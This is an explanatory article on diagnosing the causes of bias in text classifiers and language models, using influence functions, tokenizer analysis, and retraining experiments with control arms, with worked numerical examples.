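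Three versions of OLMo then wrote more than 3 million short texts about the same occupations. The base model's texts followed the imbalance in Dolma and slightly amplified it. Instruction tuning increased the share of women, but stereotypical associations remained. An input-space diagnosis might have flagged the occupations with the most extreme results, whereas the counts suggest that women are underrepresented across most of the data.

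This is a correlation, and the researchers did not retrain the model with any documents removed. Dolma and the model's texts both resemble the real workforce, so they would probably agree to some extent even if the model had learned its associations from other text in Dolma.

Gadhia and colleagues found that the odds of a female character more than doubled, an increase that counts from the training data can't explain. In the 2.1 million examples for OLMo 3's instruction tuning, female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones, and most of the 15 occupations appeared more often with men.

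Vo and colleagues searched the same instruction data for examples that matched a question's key words and contained the model's favourite answer. They could trace only a small fraction of the 1,590 biased questions to a specific example. A bias may come from thousands of texts that each contribute a little, and some of those texts may not contain the search words.

### Estimating what would happen without a document

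The direct way to measure a document's contribution is to remove it and train the model again. With millions of documents this is impossible, so researchers estimate the result with influence functions. For the removal of one training example z, the estimate is:

new θ ≈ θ + (1/n) × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and n for the number of training examples. ∇L(z, θ) is the slope of the model's error on z, which shows how z affects the parameters during training. H is the curvature of the average error, or how sharply that error rises as the parameters move away from their best values.

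A very small classifier makes this concrete. It has one parameter, its output for comments containing "she", and it learns by minimizing the squared difference between that output and the labels. Six of its ten training comments have the label toxic (1) and four have the label harmless (0), so it learns an output of 0.6. For one of the toxic comments, the slope is 2 × (0.6 − 1) = −0.8, and the curvature is 2. The estimated output without that comment is:

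0.6 + (1/10) × (1/2) × (−0.8) = 0.56

Retraining on the other nine comments would give 5/9, or 0.556, so the estimate is close. Such estimates tend to be less accurate when the removed examples make up a large part of the data, or when the network is too complex for slope and curvature at one point to describe its behaviour well.

Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, developed this approach for bias. They studied word embeddings, which they trained with a method called GloVe on Simple English Wikipedia and on 20 years of *New York Times* articles. One of their measures compared science words with arts words:

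bias = (average for science words − average for arts words) / standard deviation

Each word's value is its similarity to male words minus its similarity to female words, so a positive bias means that the embeddings associate science with men. The bias for the *Times* was 1.14.

Computing the full curvature for so many parameters would have been impractical. Brunet and colleagues therefore treated everything except the main word vectors as fixed, so they could estimate the change in each word's vector separately. They could then predict how removing any one article from the collection would change the bias.

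Next they checked the predictions by retraining. Removing one article changed the bias less than a new random seed did, so they removed sets of articles and trained several models for each set. The predicted and actual changes agreed almost perfectly, with an r² of at least 0.985. Removing a set changed the bias significantly for 38 of the 40 sets the method selected, but for only two of the 36 sets the researchers picked at random. The random sets served as a control arm, a comparison in which researchers retrain the model after a change that the diagnosis did not recommend. This control tested whether removing any articles at all would have had the same effect.

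A simpler method based on word counts did much worse. On the Wikipedia data, removing its ten highest-ranked articles reduced the bias by 4%, compared with 40% for the influence method's top ten. Some of the most influential *Times* articles contained none of the science or arts words in the measure, only synonyms.

If a CV-ranking program used these embeddings, an input-space diagnosis might flag "she" or "astronomy". A developer who then searched the training articles for the science words in the measure would miss some of the articles that contributed most to the bias.

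Some of the method's success reflects a weakness in the measure, which gives rare words as much weight as common ones even though a few articles can greatly change a rare word's embedding. Many influential articles contained "hers" or dealt with astronomy, and "hers" and "astronomy" were among the rarest words tested. Removing 0.07% of the *Times* articles reversed the bias score. But the effect extended beyond GloVe to word2vec, a different kind of embedding. Its bias fell from 1.35 to 0.11 when Brunet and colleagues removed the 10,000 most influential articles, less than 1% of the collection.

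### Influence in large language models

Most language models are trained in several stages, which makes influence harder to estimate. In *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended the influence formula to trace a tuned model's output back to its pre-training data. They combine the curvature from pre-training with the curvature from later tuning. Their method assumes that tuning moves the parameters only a short distance. In two models they checked, that distance was at most 8% of the size of the original parameters.

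Dolly, a model with about 3 billion parameters, produced a dehumanizing comment about Asian people after a prompt asked for a toxic one. A method for tracing outputs to training data found that the most influential pre-training text was a joke definition of "Asians" about Chinese food and a "chopstick mafia".

The joke relies on a stereotype, but it is weak evidence of what caused Dolly's output. To save time, the method first narrows the training data to texts that resemble the prompt, so any result would probably have been about Asian people. Bao and colleagues did not remove the joke and retrain Dolly to see whether the output changed. They had tested their approximation on a network with about 1.6 million parameters, also without retraining. Its ranking of training texts correlated at 0.61 with the ranking from a slower influence estimate. A diagnosis based only on the input would have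 flagged the word "Asians" in the prompt.

In *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) added 150 gender-biased biographies to 10,000 ordinary ones, then tuned two language models to predict each person's occupation. To find the biased biographies, they collected 50 biased outputs and calculated the direction in which each output and each training example would move the model's parameters. They removed the 100 training examples whose directions were most similar to those of the outputs, then retrained the models.

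The table shows the share of male physicians that each model recognized as physicians, minus the same share for female physicians.

| Training data | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Without the biased biographies | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| With the biased biographies | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| After removing 100 examples chosen by influence | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| After removing 100 examples chosen by text similarity | 0.28 | 0.04 |

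In the first two rows, bias rose in both models when the researchers added the biographies, which is good evidence that the biographies caused it. A diagnosis of the biased models would probably have flagged "she", an ordinary word in a physician's biography, although the fault was in 1.5% of the training examples.

The results of removing examples are harder to interpret. The 100 examples chosen by influence included 61 biased biographies for Llama and 67 for Gemma, but removing all 100 eliminated only a sixth of the added gap in Llama and all of it in Gemma. The 100 chosen by text similarity included 50 biased biographies, and removing all 100 made Llama's gap much larger. Pan and colleagues suggest that text similarity also discarded useful examples, but it removed only 11 more harmless examples, out of about 10,000, than influence did. The random seed may explain some of these differences.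 The published results give one gap per model and no comparison with removing 100 random examples.

The choice of tracing method also affects which texts appear responsible. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one type of method may give an incomplete view, and that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim. Removing the suspected texts and retraining the model is a better check than an estimate from a second tracing method.

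### How the tokenizer splits pronouns

A tokenizer can contribute to bias, for example in how a model handles neopronouns such as "xe" and "xem", which some non-binary people use. Many tokenizers build their vocabulary by repeatedly merging letters and word pieces that often occur together. A common pronoun such as "she" becomes one token, while a rare one such as "xem" may stay split into pieces such as "x" and "em". The model then has to learn to use those pieces together as a pronoun, although each also occurs in many unrelated words.

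Ovalle, Mehrabi and colleagues (2023), in *Tokenization Matters*, tested whether this splitting leads models to misgender people. They kept neopronouns whole during tokenization, like "he" and "she", and tuned models on text containing them. For comparison, they tuned models with the ordinary tokenizer. Accuracy with neopronouns was about 14% with ordinary tuning and 58% with their methods.

This is a stronger test than Yang's dialect test, which gave a finished model a problem split into characters, because here the model was tuned with the new tokenization. However, the researchers also used a second technique, which draws on what a model has already learned about common pronouns, so better tokenization may not explain the whole gain. A model also has fewer examples of rare words to learn from, however the tokenizer splits them.

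An input-space diagnosis would correctly identify "xem" as a word associated with errors. The most obvious fix would be to add more training sentences containing it. That could help, but the tokenizer would still split the word in every new sentence.

### Architecture, compression and training method

A clean test of architecture is expensive because changing the network usually means pre-training it again. But an auditor can learn something about the bias towards early text by changing the order of the input. Suppose the recruiter in the earlier example pastes men's CVs in first, and the model selects whichever CVs come first. A count of words in the selected CVs would point to "he" and men's names. Reversing the order would make the model select the women, even though every word in the CVs stayed the same. This would rule out the pronouns as the explanation, but the preference for early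 CVs could still come from the training data as well as the architecture.

Compression is easier to isolate, because the original and quantized models have had the same training. A developer can adapt Hua and colleagues' comparison for diagnosis by running every counterfactual pair through both versions. If a pair fails only in the quantized version, compression is the likely cause. A developer who tested only the quantized model might flag "nurse" and collect new training data, when storing the parameters at higher precision would fix the problem.

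*How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) examines a change to the training method. Differential privacy limits how much a model can learn from any single training example, usually by adding noise to the model's updates. It reduced bias on a test that compared the probabilities models gave to stereotypical and other sentences, but did not consistently reduce it in generated text, question answering or classification of data in tables.

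The effect of a training change can therefore depend on the test. A method that scores words from sentence probabilities, as Gamboa and Lee's does, might show less bias after such a change even if the model's written answers were as biased as before. Because the method only produces a list of scored words, its results wouldn't show that the training method had affected the scores.

### Bias from the surrounding software

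Researchers can test for causes outside the model without any retraining. For example, when Neumann and colleagues moved demographic information from the user's message to the system prompt, bias increased. An input-space diagnosis limited to user messages would then have flagged nothing. One that included the system prompt would have flagged the words for the social group, although the increase came from where the company's software had placed them.

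Retrieved documents can have a similar effect. Many products search a database and add the results to the prompt before the model answers. Suppose a company's assistant searches for employees' past reviews before recommending promotions, and the search tends to find harsher reviews for women. The auditor can test the effects of the name and the reviews separately, much as Itzhak and colleagues separated the effects of pre-training and instruction data. The table shows invented promotion rates for otherwise identical requests.

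| Name in the request | With the reviews found for John | With the reviews found for Aisha |
|---|---|---|
| John | 60% | 46% |
| Aisha | 59% | 45% |

An ordinary counterfactual pair changes only the name in the request, but the software then fetches different reviews. The rate falls from 60% to 45%, so a diagnosis based on this pair would flag "Aisha". Keeping the reviews fixed shows that the name itself accounts for only 1 of the 15 percentage points. The other 14 come from the reviews, so the developer should fix the search first.

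## Re-training a model to test a diagnosis

A diagnosis usually suggests a repair. A developer can make the repair, retrain the model and count the remaining violations. A lower count suggests that the diagnosis was right but does not prove it. Soremekun and colleagues concluded from two such experiments with Astraea that their diagnoses were right.

### Astraea's experiments

Both experiments used a sentiment classifier. In the first, Astraea's directed phase supplied new sentences rich in high-error tokens. The researchers labeled a sentence positive if it contained a positive emotion word such as "excited", and negative if it contained a negative emotion word. They then trained five new models on the original training data plus a random sample of these sentences, with the added sample ranging from 1% to 5% of the size of the original data.

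Violations fell by 43% with the 1% addition and by 93% with the 5% addition. The average reduction was 76%. Accuracy fell from 87% to an average of 85.58%.

Both the tests and the added sentences in this experiment came from Astraea, so the models could have done well by learning the grammar's few sentence patterns. The second experiment used sentences from Winogender, which have a different structure. The researchers inserted the five or ten tokens with the most errors, such as the occupations that had shown the most bias. They tried 13 amounts of added data, from 0.25% to 10%, and trained ten models for each amount, drawing a new sample of sentences every time.

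| Added data | Cut in violations, Astraea's sentences | Cut, Winogender with top five tokens | Cut, Winogender with top ten tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | – | 35% | 32% |
| 1% | 43% | 39% | 36% |
| 5% | 93% | 50% | 45% |
| 10% | – | 66% | 62% |

The average reduction on Winogender sentences was 51%, although the paper's introduction gives 45%. The paper's raw violation counts are also confusing because they cover different numbers of tests, so only the rates are comparable. The original model had 2,592 violations, a rate of 14.4%, which implies 18,000 tests. The models with 0.25% added data had 16,966 violations, but that count pools ten models and about 180,000 tests, so the rate is only 9.4%.

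With 5% added data, the reduction was 93% on Astraea's own sentences and 50% on Winogender's. The two tests used different mixes of words, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the improvement depended on the grammar's sentence patterns.

### What the fall in violations shows

Soremekun and colleagues apply their conclusion about the input space to every task and system they studied, but they re-trained only one kind of classifier on one task. The re-training experiments provide no direct evidence about coreference, missing words or Google's commercial service.

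Even for the sentiment classifier, the repair could have worked by filling a gap in the training data. The researchers acknowledge that their test sentences are mostly unlike the models' training data. They say, for example, that a model trained on film reviews should also handle conversational sentences. Such a model may have seen few sentences as short as "The CEO feels enraged". Adding short sentences with correct labels could teach it to rely on the emotion word and ignore the rest, including the occupation. If so, sentences about bakers and clerks might have worked as well as those about the flagged occupations.

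A control arm with unflagged tokens would test this, but the paper doesn't report one. The nearest comparison is between the top five and the top ten tokens. Both sets contain high-error tokens, so neither is a control. The researchers say that the top five gave better results in 12 of the 13 cases, but their percentages show 11, with the top ten ahead at 0.5% and 7%. The original model's violation rate also differs between the two sets (14.4% and 12.3%), so the test sentences were different. The 130 models are just enough for ten at each of the 13 amounts, so the researchers may have tested the same models on both sets.

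A simpler check, which requires no further training, would be to use Astraea to recalculate the anomaly indices for the re-trained model. If the repair had halved every occupation's error rate, the median and the median absolute deviation would halve too, leaving every index unchanged. In the invented example with six occupations, the CEO's error rate would fall from 60% to 30%, but its index would still be 11.25. If the repair had mainly helped the flagged occupations, their indices would fall. The paper reports only the overall drop in violations, which could occur in either case.

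### Success as weak evidence

Bayes' rule gives a way to measure how much a successful re-training should change a developer's mind. Call a diagnosis right if the model's treatment of the flagged tokens is what needs fixing, and wrong if sentences with other tokens would help just as much. Suppose that violations fall with probability 0.95 when the diagnosis is right and 0.8 when it is wrong. The second figure is high because extra sentences with clear labels can help in many ways. If the developer starts out thinking that the diagnosis has a 50% chance of being right, then after a success:

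Pr(right, given success) = (0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.54

The developer's confidence rises by only four percentage points. Repeating the experiment adds little, because the repair should also succeed every time if the rival explanation is true. The 130 models are good evidence that the repair works, but they are not 130 separate tests of the diagnosis.

A control arm makes the test of the diagnosis stricter. Suppose there is a 0.8 probability that sentences with flagged tokens clearly outperform sentences with unflagged tokens if the diagnosis is right, but only a 0.1 probability if it is wrong. This result would raise the developer's confidence in the diagnosis from 50% to 89%.

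### A control arm for toxicity data

Dixon and colleagues had already used a control arm in their work on Wikipedia comments. They reached their diagnosis by counting words in the training data rather than in failed tests.

For each of the most affected terms, they added enough harmless text containing the term to bring its share of toxic examples down to the overall level. They did this separately for short and long comments because toxic comments tended to be short. The 4,620 added texts came from Wikipedia articles, which the team assumed were harmless. They checked 1,000 samples and found that 99.5% were harmless.

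The control model had the same architecture and also received 4,620 texts from Wikipedia articles, but the researchers chose these at random. They trained each version ten times and measured how much its error rates varied between identity terms:

false positive difference = Σ |overall false positive rate − rate for term t|

A false positive here is a harmless comment that the model marks as toxic. The table also gives each model's AUC, the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one.

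| | Original data | Random text added | Identity-term text added |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive difference | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
| False negative difference | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |
| AUC on ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |

There are about 50 terms and the rates are between 0 and 1, so a sum of 74.13 must cover more than one model. If it covers all ten, the average difference per term was about 15 percentage points in the original and 11 after the repair.

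The chosen text reduced the false positive difference by 29%, while the random text slightly increased it. More data, more harmless examples and an encyclopedic style therefore cannot alone explain the improvement. The control is imperfect because the researchers matched the chosen texts by length but describe the control texts only as random. Still, this is much stronger evidence for a diagnosis than Astraea's experiments provide.

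Dixon and colleagues' repair, like Astraea's, adds sentences containing particular words. But they attribute the bias to the dataset, which is the better description because their repair corrected an imbalance they had measured in the training data.

### The repair in a commercial product

Google's Perspective API, a service that scores comments for toxicity, later adopted this repair. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) compares the service's first toxicity model with its sixth. One measure is the chance that a harmless comment about a group scores lower than a toxic comment from the rest of the data. On simple template sentences, this chance rose from 0.43 to 0.91 for "homosexual" and from 0.57 to 0.84 for "gay".

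They also collected 1.8 million real comments and had people label the groups mentioned in 450,000 of them. On comments under 100 characters, the sixth model did better for most groups. Across comments of all lengths, the two models differed much less. This fits the repair, which had added the most text at short lengths, where the imbalance was greatest.

The two models were several versions apart, so other changes could have contributed. However, the developers had added no harmless text for Black and Asian people, and the scores for short comments about those groups did not improve. These groups serve as a natural control, because a general improvement in the model should have helped them too. The result for Black people is more informative, because the scores for that group were among the most biased and had plenty of room to improve.

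### Changing the balance without adding words

Dixon and colleagues' control text contained different words from the chosen text, so their comparison can't show whether the model needed more examples of identity terms or a better balance of labels for them. Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, came close to separating these explanations. They trained one comparison model in which every comment containing an identity term, toxic or harmless, counted ten times as much. This gave the terms more weight without changing their balance of labels. The false positive difference on template sentences rose from 2.77 to 2.90, so extra exposure to the terms did not help.

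Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity*, changed the balance without adding or editing any text. They gave each training example a weight:

w = Q(y) / P(y | z)

P(y | z) is the share of comments with identity term z that have label y, and Q(y) is the share that should have label y regardless of the term. In the Wikipedia data, 57.4% of comments containing "gay" were toxic, compared with 9.6% of all comments. If Q is set to the overall share, a toxic comment containing "gay" gets a weight of 0.096/0.574 = 0.17 and a non-toxic one gets 0.904/0.426 = 2.12. After weighting, toxic comments make up 9.6% of the total weight for "gay", as they do for every other term.

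Across three datasets, changing only the weight of each label reduced bias about as well as methods that add or alter text. The training sentences stayed the same, so for toxicity data this is good evidence that the association between words and labels caused the bias.

Re-training does not show how the association arose. In the earlier example of two companies, prejudiced labellers at one and an unusual choice of comments at the other produced the same rates, 60% toxic for "she" and 30% for "he". Re-training with both rates weighted to 45% would succeed at both companies, giving each a classifier that treats the pronouns alike. The first company would still have 30 wrong labels in its data.

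### Training on swapped words

Another repair is counterfactual augmentation, one of the methods compared in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*. The developer adds copies of the training texts with the sensitive tokens swapped and the labels unchanged. A model trained on pairs of comments that have the same label and differ only in using "gay" or "straight" is less likely to treat the two words differently.

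Wang and colleagues applied this to BERT. For race, average individual unfairness fell from 3.17 to 0.50 percentage points. But the gap between Black and white people in false negative rates, the shares of toxic comments that the model misses, grew from 10.04 to 18.45 points. The gap in false positive rates also grew, from 0.50 to 5.88 points. Their formula adds up each group's distance from the average, which equals the gap between the groups when there are only two.

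These results are compatible because individual and group fairness can move in opposite directions. One possible explanation is that the original model used a racial term as a hint that a comment was toxic. Without that hint, the retrained model might miss more of the toxic comments that contain few other warning signs, and such comments may be more common for one group. The trade-off is not inevitable, since the false negative disparity fell for both gender and religion.

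A repair that works in one case may not work in another. In the same study, Wang and colleagues also tried balancing the labels within each group, a method they credit to Dixon and colleagues. Individual unfairness fell for religion but rose from 3.17 to 4.43 for race.

Swapping also depends on the list of words. In *Fairness for Text Classification Tasks with Identity Information Data Augmentation Methods*, Wadhwa, Bhambhani and colleagues (2022) started with ten known pairs, such as "man" and "woman", and used word embeddings to find more. They kept a new pair only if its two words had enough neighbours in common. They then measured how much a classifier's output on toxic and harmless comments changed when they swapped words from the longer list.

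The average change was 0.0084 for the original classifier and 0.0086 after training on swaps of the ten known pairs. Training with the longer list reduced it to 0.0045, but that list was used for both training and testing, which favours it. In a smaller set of hate speech, even the ten pairs helped somewhat, cutting the change from 0.0671 to 0.0573. Their lack of benefit on the larger set shows that a repair for some words may do little for others, which a developer would miss by re-testing only the flagged tokens.

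### Penalizing attribution scores

Liu and Avci's main method does not change the training data at all. It adds a penalty whenever an identity term receives a high attribution score:

loss = classification loss + λ × Σ aᵢ²

Here aᵢ is the integrated-gradients score of each identity term, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Before the change, the classifier gave "I am gay" a 91.5% probability of being toxic and "I am straight" 8.5%. Afterwards, the figures were 14.1% and 14.4%. Over five training runs, the average false positive difference on template sentences fell from 2.77 to 0.01.

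Results on real comments changed much less. Among comments with identity terms, false positives fell from 1.1% to 0.8% of the total, and false negatives rose from 5.7% to 5.8%. Liu and Avci relied mainly on templates because the real test comments had the same skew as the training data.

This experiment shows that a repair can succeed without identifying the cause. The classifier learned from Wikipedia comments in which identity terms appeared unusually often in toxic examples. The penalty prevented the model from using that association but left the imbalance in the data. A developer would be wrong to conclude from the repair's success that the fault lay in the input words or the architecture.

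Wang and colleagues tested similar penalties with several attribution methods. They chose each penalty's strength by how well it balanced accuracy and fairness on separate validation comments, then averaged the results over three runs. The penalties consistently reduced the disparity in false negative rates and also reduced individual unfairness for race. However, the researchers selected a separate model for each fairness measure, so a developer who deploys one model might not get all of these improvements.

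A penalty may also hide bias from the scores without removing it. Wang and colleagues checked whether attribution could still pick out biased predictions in BERT models trained with penalties for race. Occlusion and most L2-norm gradient scores worked about as well as before. Attention weights became much less useful, especially if the penalty had also used attention, and integrated gradients did worse after gradient-based penalties. It is therefore safer to judge the repaired model by swapping the words and comparing the outputs than by using the same score that training pushed down.

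### Designing a better test

A sound re-training test needs to separate the effect of the recommended change from the effects of everything that comes with it. For Astraea's classifier, the most important control would add the same number of sentences from the same grammar, with the same mix of labels and emotion words, but with unflagged occupations. A second control could add ordinary examples like those already in the training data, and a third could re-train on the original data with new seeds.

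The table gives invented violation rates for two situations, one where the classifier handles a few occupations badly and one where it handles all short sentences badly.

| Training data | Problem with a few occupations | Problem with all short sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Original data, new seeds | 14% | 14% |
| Ordinary examples added | 14% | 14% |
| Unflagged occupations added | 13% | 7% |
| Flagged occupations added | 7% | 7% |

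The relevant comparison for the diagnosis is between the last two rows, which differ by 6 percentage points in the first case and are equal in the second. A developer who compared only the first and last rows would miss this, because violations halve in both cases.

Even a difference of 6 points would support only the claim that the flagged words are the right ones to work on. The bias could still come from a lack of training examples with those words, wrong labels on the existing examples, or a tokenizer that splits the words badly. To distinguish these causes, the developer would need separate re-training runs that each change one of them, much as cross-tuning swaps the instruction data but keeps the pre-trained model.

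Each arm also needs several seeds. Suppose that violation rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and that the real difference between the two arms is 3 points. The standard error of the measured difference with n runs per arm is:

√(2 × 2² / n)

Three runs per arm give a standard error of 1.6 points, so a difference of 3 points could easily be chance. With ten runs per arm, the standard error falls to 0.9 points and the same difference is fairly clear. Each run should also use a new sample of added sentences, as Soremekun and colleagues did in their second experiment.

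The test sentences should include forms that the repair did not cover. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) shows how much this can matter. It examines hints such as "I believe the answer is B", which can lead a language model to change its answer. Consistency training teaches the model to answer the same way with and without the hint, so it resembles training on counterfactual pairs. The paper compares four training methods on two models, using three seeds and a control trained without the hint.

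All four methods reduced the effect of the hint. But every training example had placed the hint before the question, and the improvement was usually much smaller in tests that placed it after the answer options. One method removed 82% of harmful hint-following in Llama 3.1 when the hint came before the options and 17% when it came after them, even for hints that the original model had followed about equally often in both positions.

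The improvement also left much of the original mechanism in place. Gupta and colleagues took a few attention heads already known to carry hints to the answer and reset them to the values they have without the hint. This corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors that the hint caused, while resetting random heads corrected at most 12%. Violations can therefore become rarer even though the part of the network that produces them works much as before.

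A second fairness measure can reveal problems that the first one misses, as it did for BERT and race. Accuracy matters too, because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a model that gives every text the same answer has no differences in error rates between groups but is useless. A similar problem occurred on a smaller scale in the experiments by Gupta and colleagues, where one version of Gemma 2 answered D to 54% of questions without a hint. This made it look resistant to hints for A, B or C. By a stricter count that allowed for this tendency, the training had removed only 18% of harmful hint-following just after the answer options.

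For the same reason, a developer who re-trains a sentiment classifier should check its accuracy on the generated test sentences as well as on ordinary text.

It also helps to write down the expected result before training. Gupta and colleagues did this and reported the predictions that failed, including one that every method would at least halve the effect of the trained hint on Gemma. For Astraea, a useful prediction would state how far the flagged arm should outperform the unflagged arm, and on which sentences, because a prediction that violations will fall is too easy to satisfy.

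### When re-training fails

In the Bayesian example, a failed test is more informative than a successful one. The probability that violations don't decrease is 0.05 if the diagnosis is right and 0.2 if it is wrong, so a failure lowers the developer's confidence in the diagnosis from 50% to 20%.

That calculation assumes the repair nearly always works when the diagnosis is right, which may be too optimistic. The developer may have added too few sentences or labeled them badly. Soremekun and colleagues acknowledge that their labeling rule is reliable only for their own grammar, and that such a rule would be hard to write for a more complex one. The repair might also cover too few words. Wadhwa and colleagues' ten pairs did not reduce the average change on the toxic comments, but the longer list did, so concluding from the first result that identity words didn't matter would have been a mistake.

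Removing data can fail for similar reasons. Pan and colleagues knew that the biased biographies they planted had widened Llama's gap between male and female physicians, but removing some of them hardly narrowed it. That failure was due more to an incomplete repair, or perhaps an unlucky seed, than to a wrong diagnosis.

A developer can check whether the repair is strong enough by planting a fault with a known cause. For example, they could add training sentences in which a made-up job title always has a negative label, confirm that the retrained classifier fails tests containing that title, and then apply the same repair. If the repair removes the planted fault but leaves the violations for "CEO" unchanged, the diagnosis of "CEO" is probably wrong or incomplete. If the planted fault also remains, the developer has learned only that the repair is too weak, and should improve it before giving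 up on the diagnosis.
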